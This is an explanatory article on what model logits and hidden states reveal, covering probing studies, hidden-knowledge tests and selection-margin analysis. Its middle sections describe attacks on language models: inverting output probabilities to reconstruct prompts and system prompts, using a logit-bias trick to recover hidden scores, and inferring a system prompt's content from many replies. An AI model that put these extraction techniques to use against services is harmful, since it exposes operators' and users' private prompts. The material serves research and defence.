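The same geometry explains how the logits can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. In the example, "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by a − b. If the hidden state changes from (2, 1) to (3, 2), that lead stays at 1, but Canberra's lead over "Melbourne" grows from 3 to 5. The choice between two tokens depends on a single direction in the hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can therefore vary along 4,095 independent directions without changing that choice, and most of them alter the scores of other tokens.

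Fedzechkina and colleagues, at Apple, measured how much information about a picture gets through in this way. They used three open models that accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. Half of their material came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, which vary in size, material and colour. They asked about each object in 2,400 of these scenes, using a description just long enough to single it out, such as “yellow sphere”. They also asked about objects that weren't there. The remaining images were everyday photographs from MSCOCO, with questions about things such as cats and bicycles.

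The researchers then trained linear probes to read properties of the image from the hidden states and from sets of logits of different sizes. They kept all questions about the same image in the same data split, so no probe was tested on an image it had seen in training. Instead of picking the “top k” tokens separately for each question, they used the k tokens that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training data, so some of these tokens could rank quite low for any one question.

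For Qwen3-VL-8B and the computer-generated scenes, the probes achieved these results:

| What the probe sees | Colour of the object (chance 0.12) | Shape (chance 0.33) | Size (chance 0.50) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| “Yes” and “No” only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All spellings of yes and no (10–13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
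| As many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| The best hidden state | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" contain almost no information about the object's colour. Thirty or forty logits, about as many as the model has layers, contain nearly as much as the best hidden state. The other two models follow the same pattern. For LLaVA-7B, accuracy for colour rises from 0.14 to 0.78 with as many logits as layers, compared with 0.81 for the hidden state. For Llama-3.2-11B, it rises from 0.14 to 0.60, compared with 0.78.

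Some of this information comes from the question, not the picture. The question always gave the object's shape, so a probe that recovers the shape may only be detecting the word “sphere” in the prompt. The same applies to colour when the question included it. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties a question mentioned from those it didn't. The probes recovered the mentioned properties more accurately, but they also recovered the others with good accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers, and the model must have taken those from the picture. The 0.84 for colour is an average over both kinds of question, so it probably overstates how accurately a probe can recover a colour the question didn't mention.

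The logits contained less information about objects that the question was not about. In four tests, probes predicted whether any other object in the scene had a given colour, size, material or shape, with a chance level of 0.50. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.57 with as many logits as layers. With fifteen times as many, roughly 500 to 600, two of the four scores rose to 0.75 and 0.72, while the other two were at chance. Probes on the hidden state scored between 0.65 and 0.87. In the photographs, a probe predicted whether a person was present when the question was about something else. It was right 50% of the time from the logits for “Yes” and “No”, which is chance, 73% from twice as many logits as layers, and 92% from 13 times as many.

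#### With only 20 scores visible

To simulate what users of many commercial services can see, Fedzechkina and colleagues kept the 20 highest logits for each question and replaced the others with the lowest of those 20. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy for the object's colour dropped from 0.84 to 0.37 with as many tokens as layers, and stayed at or below 0.48 with larger sets of tokens. The results for a person in the photographs dropped to between 0.52 and 0.58.

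The probes that reached 0.84 and 0.37 used the same tokens and differed only in that the second lacked the exact scores of tokens ranked below 20th. On this task, therefore, the low-ranked words' scores contain most of what a probe can read about the colour. This does not show that the model treated any of those words as a possible reply to a yes/no question. The directions that encode the colour happen to affect their scores.

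An attacker would not need many examples to exploit the remaining information. In a test on two of the properties, probes did better than chance after about 100 training questions, even when only 20 scores were visible, and they improved little beyond 5,000 questions.

#### What bears on the answer and what merely leaks

Unlike the material of a sphere, the quality of the picture can affect whether the answer is right, because a model may miss an object in a blurred picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues added three kinds of noise to the images and found that the models increasingly switched from “yes” to “no” although the object was still there. In a check with about 1,000 photographs, the average probability that LLaVA-7B gave to “yes” fell from 0.837 to 0.031 under the strongest random noise. If a probe of the logits shows that the image is noisy, that is therefore a reason to distrust a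 “no”.

Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the top two logits already reveal the level and type of noise with high accuracy, but their results for the computer-generated scenes are weaker. When the probes used the top two logits, their error in the noise level was 0.77 or 0.78 for the three models, where 1.00 means no information, and they identified the type of noise 37% to 51% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the probes used the logits for all spellings of yes and no, the error for Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 0.10 and the accuracy for the type rose to 72%. As with the leaks, most of the useful information was in the additional logits.

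That makes it hard to block the leaks and keep the rest. It also means that a probe's high score on low-ranked tokens doesn't by itself show unused knowledge about the question, because models keep a lot of information that is irrelevant to the current question.

### Reconstructing the prompt

If a few dozen scores reveal an object's colour, all of them together might reveal the whole prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this with next-token probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion*. They trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities that a target model gave for the first token of its reply, then tested it on prompts it had not seen. They also tested weaker forms of access and found that even text without any probabilities reveals something about the prompt.

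Nazir and colleagues improved on this with the algebra described above. Their inverter doesn't receive the whole list of probabilities. It receives a compressed version with as many numbers as the hidden state, which is small enough to supply one for every token of the reply. They trained it on two million instructions, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat as the main target. The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word:

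| Method | Prompts like those in training | Requests for code | Conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, basic method | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Morris and colleagues, version tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Earlier method using only the text of replies | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, first token | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
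| Nazir and colleagues, 16 tokens | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The inverter hardly needs the top-ranked tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of D = 4,096 numbers, so a random set of D + 100 tokens covers about 13% of the vocabulary. On average, the set includes one or two of the ten highest-ranked tokens for a given prompt, and the other 4,000 or more are implausible replies. The set's probabilities for the first token are enough to recover a quarter of the prompts exactly. But the low ranks don't hold separate information about the prompt. A set of mostly high-ranked tokens should work equally well, since any D + 1 independent probabilities carry the same information.

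Most of the improvement comes from the later tokens of the reply, which complicates the comparison. Chat models often paraphrase the prompt, and each new hidden state depends on the text so far, so an inverter that sees 64 steps also benefits from information in the visible text. In one example from Nazir and colleagues, the word “afraid” in the prompt became recoverable after the model had written “fear”. In another, “felt” became recoverable after the model had written “have”, which offers no clue to it. The text-only method indicates how much the reply itself reveals. It beats both versions of the method by Morris and colleagues on requests for code, but is far behind the 64-step inverter on all three sets. Because it is a different system, isolating the contribution of the probabilities would require training the same inverter on the chosen tokens alone.

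The recovery rates also depend heavily on the target. From 32 tokens, the inverter for Llama 3 Instruct recovered 32.6% of the familiar kind of prompt, 21.6% of the requests for code and 5.1% of the conversations. For the base version of Llama 2, simply asking the model to repeat its prompt worked better than the inverter on two of the three sets. The most effective such request recovered 64.5% of the conversations, compared with 35.4% for the inverter. System prompts, the more likely target of a real attack, were much harder to recover. On a measure of how many words a reconstruction shares with the original, those for Llama 2 Chat scored only 38.3% and 34.1% on two collections of system prompts, compared with 25.3% and 32.2% for the text-only method.

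An inverter trained on one model also works badly on others. When Nazir and colleagues applied theirs to Mistral 7B Instruct, its reconstructions scored 37.7% on the same measure, while the text-only method scored 61.0%. They suspect that their inverter relies on features specific to the model it was trained on. That would make sense if the inverter gets much of its information from the low-ranked scores, because those scores depend more on the details of a model's output matrix than the model's wording does.

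Several later methods don't use probabilities, partly because attackers often can't get them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees one written reply to a user's prompt, or who collects many replies to find a system prompt. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text backwards, one token at a time, then uses it to generate the prompt from the reply.

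Hu and colleagues show that replies can reveal what a prompt said even when they have little to do with it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that told it to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 10,000 replies for each of four animals. (Training another model on such replies can pass on the preference.) Their method searches for the system prompt that makes the replies most probable. In 18 of 20 runs, it produced a prompt that named the animal. A similar earlier method did so in 17 runs, and seven other methods did so in none.

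A reader of those replies would see only numbers. The trace of the animal is in slight shifts of probability among numbers that would all be acceptable continuations. Adding up those shifts requires many replies and access to the model.

### Which services show the scores

How much of this applies to a model depends on what its provider lets users see. Anyone can run an open model and read all its logits, for example with vLLM, a popular program that can return any number of them. For commercial services, Fedzechkina and colleagues list Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as showing the top 20.

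OpenAI has withdrawn log-probabilities from some of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log-probabilities or custom temperatures. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The changelog's November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

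Documentation may not match what the service does. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested older models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned scores for up to five tokens per position, the most they tried, but requests for more than one from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned scores for 20 tokens, but its smaller version still failed.

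Twenty scores give 19 equations, far too few to solve for thousands of unknowns. Attackers can get around this if the service lets users add a bias to the logit of a token of their choice, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. They raise the bias until the token just overtakes the top one, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' original scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to do this for about 4,600 tokens instead of all 100,277. Some providers have removed the feature, which prevents the attack.

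If a service shows no scores, a user can ask the same question many times and count how often each reply appears. This works for the top few candidates, but a token with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million replies.

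## Do the hidden states hold answers that the final ranking misplaces?

A model's final ranking comes from its last hidden state, so it can lack information that a middle layer computes and later layers discard. To look for this information, researchers score the same candidate answers twice, once from the output probabilities and once from the hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if the hidden-state score ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than any score from the output probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) introduced this definition and tested it on factual questions.

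### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Accuracy judges a model by a single answer, which can change with the decoding rule. Gekhman and colleagues instead consider every pair made up of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. For a scoring method S,

K(S) = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs).

Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of questions that S ranks without a single mistake. The test for hidden knowledge compares averages over a set of questions:

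average K(hidden states) > highest average K(output probabilities) + Δ,

where the margin Δ rules out chance differences. In practice, the researchers required a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

They give the example of the question “Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?” The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the right answer is “Volvo Buses”, with “Volvo” also acceptable. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, produced these scores:

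| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
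| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The column after the answer probability shows that probability corrected for the number of tokens in the answer. For P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability that the model replies “correct”. These three scores come from the model's output, while the last column comes from a probe of its hidden states.

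Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks “Volvo” above three of the wrong candidates and “Volvo Buses” above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives “Volvo Buses” and “BMW Group” the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly, which gives a K* of 1. But it rates “Volvo Buses” below 50% and puts “Volvo” only 0.015 above “BMW Group”. K measures only the order of the candidates, so a probe can get a perfect K while rating every candidate as probably wrong.

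*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) predicted from internal features whether a model's answer was correct, with about 75% accuracy. A classifier can do this by detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, without any information about the right answer. Detecting that uncertainty doesn't raise K, because K is based on comparing candidates for the same question, and the uncertainty is the same for all of them.

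### A test with 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions. The answer to each question was a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a work's author, since these are hard to guess. Each model generated one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels matched human labels more than 99% of the time. For 64% of questions on average, the samples did not include the answer listed in the dataset, so the researchers added it by hand.

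They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions. The probe takes the hidden state after the model has processed a question together with a candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

The probe had a higher K than P(True), which was always the best of the three output scores, for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, so if P(True) ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with that gap would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because P(True) works well for Llama.

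The comparison with answer probability has limited value because the design puts answer probability at a disadvantage. The wrong candidates are answers the model tends to give, while an added right answer is one it failed to give in 1,000 attempts. P(True) is a fairer comparison, but unlike the probe, it was not trained on labelled examples.

The definition also requires the hidden states to beat *any* output score, but the study tested three. A probe trained on the complete set of output probabilities would count as an output score too. Because those probabilities determine the last hidden state, the probe could use everything in it. This might close part of the gap, although the probe couldn't recover information that only earlier layers contain.

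A high K also doesn't mean that the model had the right answer in its hidden states when it gave a wrong one, because the probe reads the hidden state only after someone has supplied the candidate. In the Volvo example, the model's states distinguish “Volvo Buses” from “BMW” once each name is in the text, but this doesn't show that “Volvo Buses” was among the candidates the model was computing when it answered “BMW”.

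### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the right answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in about one in six of these failures, or 9% of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues also found that for 7.2% of the questions, the right answer had a probability below 1% and no correct answer had come up in any wording.

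They then used each score to choose one answer from the samples:

| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
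| Highest probe score, right answer added by hand | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, but picking the most probable sample gains 1.1 points without it. Gemma has the widest hidden-knowledge gap of the three models but gains only one point. A probe can order most pairs of answers correctly and still get the question wrong by ranking one wrong answer first.

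Adding the right answer by hand has a much larger effect, raising average accuracy to 32.0%. But the added answer comes from a database, while the others come from the model, so the probe may be detecting that difference rather than correctness.

#### Does the probe recognise the answer or its source?

The probe could have learned to favour names that look like tidy database entries, because of how Gekhman and colleagues chose its training data. They used greedy answers that exactly matched the dataset's wording as positive examples, and wrong answers sampled at the high temperature of 2 as negative examples. Such a preference would raise the scores of the answers added by hand, which are database entries.

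A preference for probable answers can't explain the result. Greedy answers are usually more probable than temperature-2 samples, so a probe that had learned to detect probability would have ranked the added answers near the bottom. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. For the questions about spouses, the judge's totals imply around 200 distinct candidates per question, so a random ordering would put the added answer first about 0.5% of the time.

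The study did not test how often the probe favors a wrong answer taken from the same database. For a question about someone's spouse, the researchers could have added the name of a different person's spouse and counted how often the probe ranked it first. If this happened 1% of the time, most of the 9% would be real recognition, but if it happened 9% of the time, there would be no evidence of recognition. Without this test, the result for answers the model never sampled is less certain than the gain from choosing among its own samples.

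In another study, the visible form of the answers explained a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, and used a probe to choose among four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect samples, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only visible features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most sets of samples included an answer without a readable conclusion, and avoiding that answer was often enough to choose correctly. Short names offer fewer such clues, but they can still differ in completeness, spelling and added words.

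### One probe for the truth and one for the choice

In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is always in the prompt, so nobody has to add it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, a study from 2025 that they revised for the conference ICML 2026, trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before the model's answer. The truth probe predicts which option is correct, and the choice probe predicts which option the model will choose. The choice probe was often more than 90% accurate. The table shows how far the truth probe's accuracy exceeded the model's own:

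| Test | What it measures | Qwen2.5 7B | Gain from truth probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain from truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age | Bias | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | Bias | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| BBH, algorithms | Reasoning | 51.0% | +4.4 | 45.1% | +5.5 |
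| BBH, language | Reasoning | 61.1% | +5.1 | 59.6% | +3.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | Knowledge | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | Knowledge | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | Knowledge | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Knowledge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | Knowledge | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

The gains are largest on the truthfulness and bias tests and close to zero on most knowledge tests. Park and colleagues report a similar contrast in their conference slides. The correlation between the two probes' scores for an option is 0.97 to 0.99 where the gap is small and 0.61 to 0.68 where it is large.

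They also describe the gap on reasoning tests as large, mainly because the truth probe and the model often pick different options. For Qwen on GSM8K, for example, the two agree on 60.3% of the questions, but the probe's accuracy is only 2.5 points higher. The probe could correct the model on at most 21.1% of the questions, and it would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one on 18.6%. Qwen solves 91.6% of GSM8K problems in its ordinary free-form replies. Its low multiple-choice score is therefore probably due more to the lack of room to work out a solution than to a solution hidden in the state before the answer.

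The way the other tests work partly explains their large gaps. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right option is “undetermined”. Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the truth probe chose it in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suspect that the model tends to give a definite answer even when it should abstain. A probe trained on BBQ questions can also learn from the labels that abstaining is often right, information the model can't get from a single prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe reached 89% accuracy on the questions about age, and always answering “undetermined” would give only about 50%.

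If the truth probes detect truth in general, they should also work on other tests. Park and colleagues used pairs of probes to edit the hidden states so that the model's choice would follow the truth probe. Edits based on one test generally had limited effect on another, with some exceptions between tests that need similar skills. For example, probes from TruthfulQA increased agreement on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points. Each truth probe therefore seems to capture both some information that applies to other tests and the conventions of its own test.

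The small gaps on knowledge tests seem to conflict with the 40% gap for factual questions, but the two studies used different models, facts and tasks. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to recognise the right option, and its hidden states identify that option about as accurately as its choices do. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the model had to produce a name on its own. P(True), which tests recognition as multiple choice does, came closest to the probe in that study. Both results would make sense if models often recognise facts that they fail to recall.

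### Comparing numbers in different notations

A model may also fail to report the result of a simple comparison. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but when the notations differed, most of the smaller ones did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study's probes read the hidden state at the end of the question.

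| Model | Prompted answer | Probe | Prompted answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

A probe could succeed even if the model never compared the numbers, because the probe could read the size of each number and do the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues checked this with probes that estimated the two sizes separately. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, the estimates were too noisy to show which was larger. For four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison did much better on such pairs. This suggests that those models had already compared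 the numbers by the end of the question.

Their prompted answers still did not reflect the result. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. The prompt included one worked example, in which the second number was smaller. In the wording shown in the paper's main text, the first number was the correct answer, but the authors describe the answer as being in the second position.

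 Whichever it was, Llama-2-7B copied the position. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, it always chose the other position instead.

The probe learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the prompted model was given only one. Fine-tuning the models on the same comparisons raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6% (last column of the table), close to the probes' average of 96.4%. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this doesn't show that the original could have given those answers. But it suggests that most of the original gap came from how the models answered, and that a little training could correct it.

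### How much is already in the output scores?

A model that always gives the same answer may still produce useful scores for its candidate answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The model answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases, although half of the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe of its hidden states was 89.8% accurate on the same cases.

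The researchers then compared the logits for “yes” and “no”. The “yes” logit was always higher, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions. In randomly chosen pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the gap ranked the two correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the probe. Moving the cut-off between “yes” and “no” to a value fitted on other logical structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. About three quarters of the probe's advantage was therefore available without looking at the hidden states. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked pairs better than the logits did by less than one percentage point.

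Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for yes/no questions, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in K, because a general tendency to say "correct" raises every candidate's P(True) score without changing the candidates' order. They also found that the hidden states had a clearer lead when the model had to check where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid. The probe ranked 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the logits.

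### Predicting which words a reader stressed

A second recent comparison between probing and prompting used a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8 27B. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave the model only the text of sentences from audiobooks and asked it to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly the reader had stressed each word. A program had worked out the correct levels from the pitch, loudness and timing of the recordings.

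| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same level for every word | 48.0% |
| Each word's most common level in the training data | 62.0% |
| Prompted model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Prompted model, 500 example sentences | 62.0% |
| Prompted model, 500 example sentences, recalibrated | 62.3% |
| Probe of the first layer, where words have no context | 62.9% |
| Probe of the best layer | 66.7% |

The 3.8-point difference between the two probes is the fairest measure of what the model adds, because the probes had the same training and differed only in whether the hidden states reflected the rest of the sentence. The prompted model did no better than looking up each word's usual level. Recalibrating its scores, a more flexible version of moving the cut-off, gained only 0.3 points. Asking it instead which words would be longest and loudest didn't help either.

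The prompted answers still contained over half of the contextual information that the best probe found. For words that readers stressed in some sentences but not in others, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how often a score ranked a stressed occurrence above an unstressed one. The prompted model's scores did so 63% of the time with 500 examples, the best probe's 69%, and the first-layer probe's 52%, which is close to chance.

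The rest is less clearly knowledge in the ordinary sense. Two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8% of the levels, so the "correct" answer partly reflects one reader's choices. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the most likely explanation for the gap is that the prompted model gives a plausible way to read the sentence, while the probe learns what the acoustic labels measure.

### Facts that another prompt brings out

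If a model can recognise a fact without recalling it, a better prompt might make it recall the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this without using hidden states. The team wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the five authors had also worked on the hidden-knowledge study.

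The researchers use two prompts to test whether a model has stored a fact. Both give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, about 116 words on average. One then has it complete the sentence, and the other has it answer a question. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable replies to at least one of these prompts are correct. It counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four other questions, which come without the Wikipedia text. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two of these questions ask in the original direction (“Where did Oasis play their first gig?”) and two ask in reverse (“Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?”).

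By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. None of the facts required several steps to work out, so Calderon and colleagues believe reasoning mostly helps the model retrieve them.

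Facts from rarely visited pages were harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of them and 99.5% of facts from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones. Reversing the questions also made recall harder, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, reversing them made no difference or made them easier for nearly all the models. This fits the small gaps that Park and colleagues found on knowledge tests.

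On this view, much apparently hidden knowledge is ordinary knowledge that the model can produce when given the right prompt. The Volvo example fits well, because the model almost never produced "Volvo Buses" but ranked it joint first when asked to judge the candidates. But rewording the question is unlikely to be enough. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect in 104 comparisons between different phrasings. More context, room to reason or a list of options did help.

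The size of their recall gap also depends on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if one of two prompts succeeds, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 75% of the time and would seem unable to recall a quarter of its stored facts. The background text might also help a model infer an answer it hadn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

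The figures for the strongest models also may not apply to the small ones in the hidden-knowledge study. Gemma 3 27B, a later and larger relative of Gemma 2 9B, had not stored 23% of the facts, and the 1-billion-parameter version had not stored 85%. Some of the small models' 1,000 wrong answers must therefore come from facts they never learned. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked first an answer that the model had never given. A direct test would be to supply the background text for those questions and ask again. If the model then answered correctly, its output would be enough to reveal the knowledge without a probe.

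## Why does a correct candidate lose to a wrong one?

A model can answer “Sydney” even though a probe or a lens finds “Canberra” in its middle layers. To study such cases, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) separately measures two things about the first token of the answer. The “read” measurement tests whether an outside procedure can decode the right token from the middle layers. The “write” measurement tests whether that token ranks first at the last layer, ignoring punctuation and other tokens without a letter or digit.

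The questions came from PopQA, a dataset of facts such as birthplaces and authors. The eight main models, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, have 1 to 8 billion parameters and each answered 14% to 28% of 500 questions correctly. The figures below come from a revised version of the study, which fixed an error in how the first processed the last hidden state.

### Readable but not chosen

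A lens might detect only that a question calls for a city, so Ruscio and Thompson compared each right token with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. The right token counts as readable if its best score between 40% and 90% of the model's depth beats the best score of every decoy. They applied this test to the failures, the questions where the right token didn't rank first, with three different readers:

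| Reader | Failures in which the right token is readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| The same probe, trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three real readers at once | 9.8–16.0% |

A reader with no information would rank the right token above eight decoys one time in nine, or 11%, which is close to the result for random labels. The trained probe exceeds its random-label version by 14 to 21 percentage points, and this difference is a better estimate of how often it finds real evidence. The readers also differ in which failures they can read. Five newer Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave similar results.

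### The selection margin

The right token loses when its logit is lower than that of its strongest rival. Ruscio and Thompson call the difference the selection margin:

M = z(a) − z(b),

where a is the right token and b the rival. To find out where the difference comes from, they averaged the last hidden state over all 500 questions. The state for any one question is this average, h̄, plus a remainder, Δh, so the margin also has two parts:

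M = h̄ · (u(a) − u(b)) + Δh · (u(a) − u(b)).

The first part is the baseline, the lead that one token would have over the other on an average question. The second part is specific to the question. In this invented example, the model gets Australia's capital wrong:

| | Baseline | Specific to the question | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 9.0 | 5.2 | 14.2 |
| Sydney | 10.1 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
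| Difference | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

The question adds 0.4 more to “Canberra” than to “Sydney”, so it favours the right answer. But “Sydney” starts 1.1 ahead and ends 0.7 ahead, which makes it about twice as probable (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

In the eight main models, the rival had a higher baseline logit than the correct candidate in 67% to 82% of failures. Common tokens tend to have higher baseline logits. The correlation between a token's baseline logit and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.50 to 0.57, so frequency accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in baseline logits.

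These figures do not show how many failures resemble the example, because the rival is the token that won, and winning tokens will tend to have high baselines whatever caused the error. In the other 18% to 33% of failures, the baseline did not favour the rival, so the question-specific part must have.

Ruscio and Thompson also removed the direction associated with word frequency from the last hidden state. The right token then won in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% when they removed a random direction. Rare words are therefore at a disadvantage, but rarity is seldom the only reason they lose.

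If two candidates are nearly tied, a small change can decide between them. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, so every number in that range was valid. On one prompt, raising the activation of a single neuron in a late layer changed the answer from 17 to 15. On another, the same neuron shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17.

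### Raising the right token's score

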